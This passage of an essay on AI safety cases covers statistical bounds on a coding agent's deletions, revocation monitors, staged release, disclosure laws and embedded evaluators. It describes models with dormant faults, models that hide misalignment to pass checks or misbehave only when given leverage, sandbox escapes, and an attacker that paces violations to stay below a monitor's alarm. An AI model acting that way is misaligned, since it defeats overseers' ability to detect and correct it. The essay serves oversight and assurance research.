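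as long as the signer's doubts about the two are unrelated. Suppose the agent attempts an unrequested deletion in one real run out of 100,000, and the signer sees a one in 1,000 chance that the gate has any flaw. The limit is then 10^-8 per run, or about 37 deletions a year. To meet the target of one, the signer would have to put the chance of a flaw in the gate below one in 36,500. A machine-checked proof of a small gate might justify such confidence, but the signer would have to be just as sure of the assumptions behind the proof.

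No similar proof exists for the agent itself, so the signer needs evidence that would look different for an agent with a dormant fault than for a perfect one. Suppose the lab inspects its training data and reward signals in a way that would uncover the cause of a dormant fault nine times out of ten. If it finds nothing, the chance of a dormant fault falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. This result depends on the nine-in-ten detection rate, so the signer needs reasons for believing that rate.

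Public use can also help distinguish an agent with a dormant fault from one without it. If a dormant fault had a 50 percent chance each week of causing a deletion that someone reports, it would have only a 1 in 64 chance of going unnoticed for six weeks. Six quiet weeks would then lower the probability of a dormant fault from 50 percent to about 1.5 percent. METR was therefore right to give weight to the weeks after release.

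But those weeks are evidence only against faults that ordinary use would trigger. Mowshowitz mentions a model that misbehaves only when it has the leverage to gain a lot, and such a model would also have caused no trouble in those six weeks. Similarly, the Nimrod's record was misleading because leaking fuel rarely met a hot duct.

Even with strong evidence of both kinds, the coding agent would miss its target. Together, the inspection and the six weeks would reduce the chance of a dormant fault to about one in 640. A fault that deletes data in one real run out of a million would cause about 3,650 deletions a year, so the expected number would still be nearly six deletions a year.

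### How doubts add up

A case with several necessary steps is usually less certain than any one of them. If a claim needs five independent subclaims, each 90 percent likely to be true, the probability that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. If the signer doesn't know how the subclaims are related, the probability could be anywhere from 50 percent, when at most one subclaim can fail, to 90 percent, when all of them fail together.

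Shared doubts help in such a chain, but they hurt when several arguments support the same claim, as the four arguments for Claim 3 do. Suppose the signer starts with a 20 percent chance that a model has severe pervasive misalignment, and a misaligned model would pass each of four checks one time in three. If the checks are independent, a misaligned model passes all four one time in 81, and four passes lower the chance of misalignment to 0.3 percent.

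Now suppose that one misaligned model in ten can hide well enough to pass every check. A misaligned model then passes all four with a probability of

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/81) = 1/9,

and the chance of misalignment is 2.7 percent, about nine times higher. Further checks with the same weakness could never bring it below 2.4 percent. Covert capabilities play this role in Anthropic's case, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

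Some engineers have proposed calculating the confidence in a whole safety case from the confidence in its parts. *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) showed that these methods can give implausible results, and found little evidence that any of them would be trustworthy in practice. The small examples above have the same limitation, since the signer has to supply the inputs. They can help find which doubt matters most, but they can't produce a number that a lab could put in a certificate.

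The hardest uncertainty to estimate is whether the list of threats is complete. Suppose each of eight listed pathways has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, and there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe through some unlisted pathway. The total risk is about 1.08 percent, and perfect safeguards on all eight listed pathways would reduce it only to 1 percent.

METR agreed in March that low risk on all eight pathways would mean a low overall risk of sabotage, although it wanted Anthropic to add an assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. Mowshowitz, writing after the summer's incidents, disagrees. He argues that Anthropic's threat model covers intentional harm, while the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in mostly did incidental damage, including to OpenAI's training process and therefore its safety research.

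More broadly, he objects that eight threats a company has already planned for aren't a fair sample of the threats it will face. Developers test a machine learning model on examples they kept out of its training, and a list of threats needs a comparable test. A lab could ask outsiders who haven't seen its list to write their own, or count how many of a year's incidents fit a list written before that year.

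Verbal ratings raise a different difficulty, because it is hard to say what would contradict them. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with either a low or a fairly high risk, and a single catastrophe could be bad luck. Smaller events could test the argument, but only if the company states in advance which ones would count. METR complained that Anthropic never said what kind or frequency of misbehavior would contradict its claims about Opus 4.6, and made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

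If the coding agent meets its target of one expected deletion a year, the chance of two or more in the first month is about 0.3 percent. The lab could therefore announce before the release that two confirmed deletions in that month would refute its case.

### Whether companies will write better cases

Researchers in safety assurance have criticized how AI researchers use the field's methods. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have sketched so far, and reworks them using methods from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

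Better methods may not be enough. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research doubted that companies would manage to show that the risk from very powerful systems is very low, or that they would stop if they couldn't. Anthropic's August report covers only the models of that time, so it doesn't settle the question. But its argument relies on many judgments that an outsider can't check, and would be hard to extend to models that are better at hiding.

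Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the discussion of verifying and auditing safety cases has started too early. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, finds companies' claims "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to confirm or refute cleanly. She wants outside investigators to produce more evidence first, by forming and testing hypotheses about the risk as scientists would, and to publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and readers could judge the evaluators' work.

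Defenders of safety cases accept much of the criticism but want to repair the method. After the Nimrod disaster, Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having people who know the aircraft write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby answer Leveson more directly in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). They ask the people writing a safety case to search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one. The script that erases a disk would be a defeater for the coding agent's case. Searching for defeaters can reduce confirmation bias, but the people who wrote the case may still overlook what they missed before, so the search works best when someone with no stake in the release does it.

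Even a weak case can make a company disclose more. Mowshowitz was skeptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic used this one to reveal alarming facts it could have kept private. A written argument also helps investigators of the kind Cotra has in mind decide where to start. Anthropic's case depends so much on Claim 1 that an independent attempt to train its models to hide misbehavior would probably be more informative than another review of the whole report.

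## Signing, publishing and withdrawing a certificate

A certificate commits a lab to more than a forecast does. Anyone can forecast that a coding agent will rarely delete the wrong files, and they lose little if they're wrong. When a lab certifies this, a named signer answers for the claim, outsiders can check it, and the lab has to withdraw it when the grounds for it no longer hold.

One way to hold a signer to the claim is to make it pay if the claim is false. Suppose the lab in the running example promises customers 10,000 dollars for each unrequested deletion. If the agent meets its target, the promise costs about 10,000 dollars a year. A lab with only 100,000 clean test runs can't rule out 300 deletions a day, which would cost it about 1.1 billion dollars a year. Customers could learn a lot from whether the lab is willing to make that promise.

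### What the law asks labs to state

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it every year. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), this report must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough. Every three months, developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally.

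None of this requires a limit on any failure rate. A lab complies by describing its tests, giving the results and reporting its conclusion, and it decides what to claim about untested behavior. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to choose their own practices and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

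SB 53 regulates the claims a lab chooses to make. Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, a frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances (DLA Piper, 2025). A California Assembly document lists this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

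The exemption suits statistical claims. It should protect a signer who gives a 95 percent bound, states the assumptions and has grounds for them, even if the bound proves false. A signer who reports one clean test and hides nine failed ones could hardly claim good faith. But the rule covers only catastrophic risks, which involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in damage, so it would not apply to the coding agent's certificate. Customers who lost files would have to rely on their contracts and ordinary consumer law.

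A defensible statement can also give readers the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A certificate that prints the estimate, the limit and the confidence together avoids this problem.

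The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a claim about untested behavior. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, a signatory has to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why a model's risks are acceptable, including its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Acceptable risk covers all future use, so the lab can't meet this duty by listing its tests, but it can give a judgment in words instead of a number.

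*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three major frontier AI bills from members of the US Congress, none of which was law in early December 2026. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Someone would then have to make a decision about untested behavior, though the evidence required would depend on the regulator. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would apply on any input, whether or not the developer had claimed anything about it.

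### Why withdrawal matters to the statistics

Singh's deployment bound, under which a dormant agent can cause failures in a fixed share of all later runs, assumes that nobody can revoke the certificate. Singh also examined what happens without that assumption. The evaluator keeps watching after release and applies a running likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far:

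1. Choose a reference rate p₀, the highest rate a sound agent should have, and α, the acceptable chance of revoking a sound agent's certificate.
2. List H suspected rates r, evenly spaced between p₀ and 1, where H is the number of runs the certificate covers. Give each a score of 1.
3. After every run, multiply each score by r/p₀ if the event occurred and by (1 − r)/(1 − p₀) if it didn't.
4. Average the scores. If the average reaches 1/α, stop the agent permanently.

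Suppose p₀ is 10 percent and α is 5 percent, so the alarm goes off at 20. For a suspected rate of 50 percent, each failure multiplies the score by 5 and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.56. Two failures in a row bring this score to 25.

False alarms are rare because an agent that fails at exactly the reference rate does not raise the scores on average. The expected multiplier is

p₀ · (r/p₀) + (1 − p₀) · (1 − r)/(1 − p₀) = r + (1 − r) = 1.

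The average score therefore always has an expected value of 1, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

With only one suspected rate, an attacker could stay below the alarm. If the evaluator tests only for 50 percent, an agent that fails in 25 percent of runs makes the score shrink over time, although it fails two and a half times as often as it should. Averaging over many suspected rates closes this gap. Singh proves that for H of at least 8, the number of failures above p₀ times the number of runs can't exceed

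√(½ · H · (ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀))) + 1,

even if the attacker can see the scores. In the example, this allows about 270 extra failures in 10,000 runs and about 3,100 in a million. The number of runs grows 100-fold while the extra failures grow only about 11-fold, so their share falls from 2.7 to 0.3 percent. Without revocation, an attacker who can raise the failure rate to 50 percent adds 400,000 failures in a million runs.

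Singh tested the monitor on simulated banking agents in 48 series of 24 tasks, with an attacker who knew the rule and saw the current score. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per series, compared with 4.71 for a monitor that used a single suspected rate. The monitor revoked the certificate in 45 of the 48 attacked series and raised no false alarms in 48 series without an attack.

Much of the improvement came from the agents completing fewer tasks, an average of 12.21 instead of 24. At the old rate of one violation for every two tasks, they would have committed about 6.1 violations. The remaining drop, to 3.81, presumably happened because an attacker held back to avoid the alarm.

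Singh's general formula is useless for failures as rare as the coding agent's, because with p₀ at 2.7 × 10^-10 it allows 1.3 billion extra deletions a year. Applying the four steps directly works much better, because the average score passes 20 by the fourteenth deletion of the year at the latest. The lab could set a simple, stricter cap by promising to withdraw the certificate at the fourth deletion in a year. If the agent meets its target of one expected deletion a year, the chance of four or more is 1.9 percent.

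The cap also limits the damage from a dormant fault, provided someone notices the deletions and the lab hears of them quickly. At 10 million runs a day, an agent that starts deleting data in 1 percent of its runs reaches its fourth deletion within about four seconds. If reports take an hour to arrive, the agent makes about 4,000 deletions before the lab can react, and if they take a day, it makes 100,000.

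Withdrawing the certificate also has to stop the agent, because Singh's proof assumes that no runs follow the alarm. A lab that hosts its agent can switch it off, but a lab that has published the weights can only announce that the certificate no longer applies.

Finally, the alarm sounds only after a failure has happened. Customers can recover from four lost folders, especially if the gate kept copies, but an attack that kills thousands of people can't be undone. Promising to withdraw a certificate after such an attack does not help justify signing it. A certificate against a single irreversible event has to rest entirely on evidence from before the release.

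### Releasing the agent in stages

A lab that can withdraw its certificate can also start with a small claim and extend it. It releases the agent to a few customers, counts their clean runs and uses the 3/n rule to decide what to claim for the next group. The table assumes that no deletions occur and leaves out the lab's own test runs, which may differ from real use.

| Stage | Runs a day | Clean real runs by the end | Upper limit on the rate | Claim for the next stage |
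|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of customers, 30 days | 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | At most 1 expected deletion a day |
| 1% of customers, 30 days | 100,000 | 3.3 million | 9.1 in 10 million | At most 0.9 a day |
| 10% of customers, 30 days | 1 million | 33.3 million | 9.0 in 100 million | At most 0.9 a day |
| All customers, 1 year | 10 million | 3.7 billion | 8.1 in 10 billion | At most 3 a year |
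| All customers, 2 more years | 10 million | 11 billion | 2.7 in 10 billion | At most 1 a year |

The claims hardly change over the first three stages because each stage is ten times larger than the one before, which cancels the tenfold improvement in the limit. After three months without a deletion, the lab can promise at most 0.9 expected deletions a day across all its customers, or about 330 a year. It reaches the original target only after three years at full scale. The lab saves the 1.1 billion dollars that the test would have cost because customers pay for these runs, but the customers also suffer any deletions. An agent that would make 37 deletions a year at full scale has a 72 percent chance of getting through the first three stages without a deletion.

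Checking the record at every stage doesn't weaken the 95 percent confidence here. Any of the limits can be false only if the agent has completed more than 3/p runs without a failure, where p is its true failure rate. The chance of that is below 5 percent, however many limits the lab announces. If a deletion occurs and the lab changes the agent, the count goes back to zero.

The customers in each stage should be a random sample. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts with good backups and simple projects, so their clean runs are weak evidence about a bank's database servers. Staged release has the advantage over testing that its runs are real, so a fault that stays dormant in tests may show up in an early stage.

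### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Customers can't check these counts themselves, so they depend on someone with access to the lab. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, after the break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic made a similar pledge.

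Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators examine it and publish their reasoned conclusions.

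For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely and could disclose how much they depended on redacted material. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

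In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models undermine their developers' control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.
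- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
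- Goodfire will analyze the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Only two seem free to talk to employees, she said, who could point out what the assessors are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The ban on publishing results about internal models seems to me the most serious restriction, since Apollo argues for embedding evaluators because important failures occur before release.

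An outside evaluator's signature makes some kinds of error much less likely. Suppose the lab repeated its test until the agent passed, and the true failure rate is 3 in 100,000. An evaluator who runs the agent on 100,000 new tasks has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Evaluators can also plant deletions to check that the grader catches them, look for runs the lab left out, and compare the public text with the private one. They have less reason than the lab to want a favorable answer. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies provide access and tokens. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may still soften a criticism.

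The evaluator's signature adds no evidence about inputs that nobody has tested. If the evaluator's 100,000 runs are also clean, the combined limit falls from 300 deletions a day to 150. But if both teams use a grader that misses delayed deletions, or the agent recognizes both tests, the second clean result has the same flaw as the first. The evaluator also has to test the complete coding agent, including the software gate that protects customers' files. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, warned in October that evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the software around it.

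### When a certificate should expire

A certificate needs an end date, but several events should end it sooner:

- **A new model version.** New weights can change the elicitation probability of every input, so clean runs of the old version no longer count. A judgment can sometimes carry over. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that its assessment of sabotage risk also applied to future models within a specified scope, as METR (2025) noted in its review. A proof about the gate carries over as long as the gate stays the same.
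- **New tools or permissions.** An agent that gains access to cloud storage can delete data that no earlier run could reach.
- **A new user group.** A hospital or bank brings tasks that were rare or absent in the test, and the limit on the rate may no longer apply.
- **An incident.** The certificate should define which incidents count. SB 53's reporting duty is no substitute, because it covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Mayer Brown (2025) lists these categories, and a lost folder fits none of them.
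- **Better elicitation.** If someone gets the agent to break out of its sandbox with a new prompt or tool, any claim that relied on its inability to do so ends that day, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The certificate should also cover a fixed number of runs. A dormant fault can do more damage the more runs the certificate authorizes, and an expiry date doesn't limit the number of runs. At 10 million runs a day, a three-month certificate covers about 900 million runs. If the agent is used ten times as much, the same certificate covers 9 billion.

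When a lab withdraws a certificate, it should leave the old text public and add the reason, so readers can tell whether the certificate was wrong or something changed. If a lab's 95 percent claims are sound and independent, the chance that ten or more out of 100 turn out false is below 3 percent. A lab with a worse record than that has been overstating its confidence, and nobody could discover this if the lab removed its failed certificates from its website.
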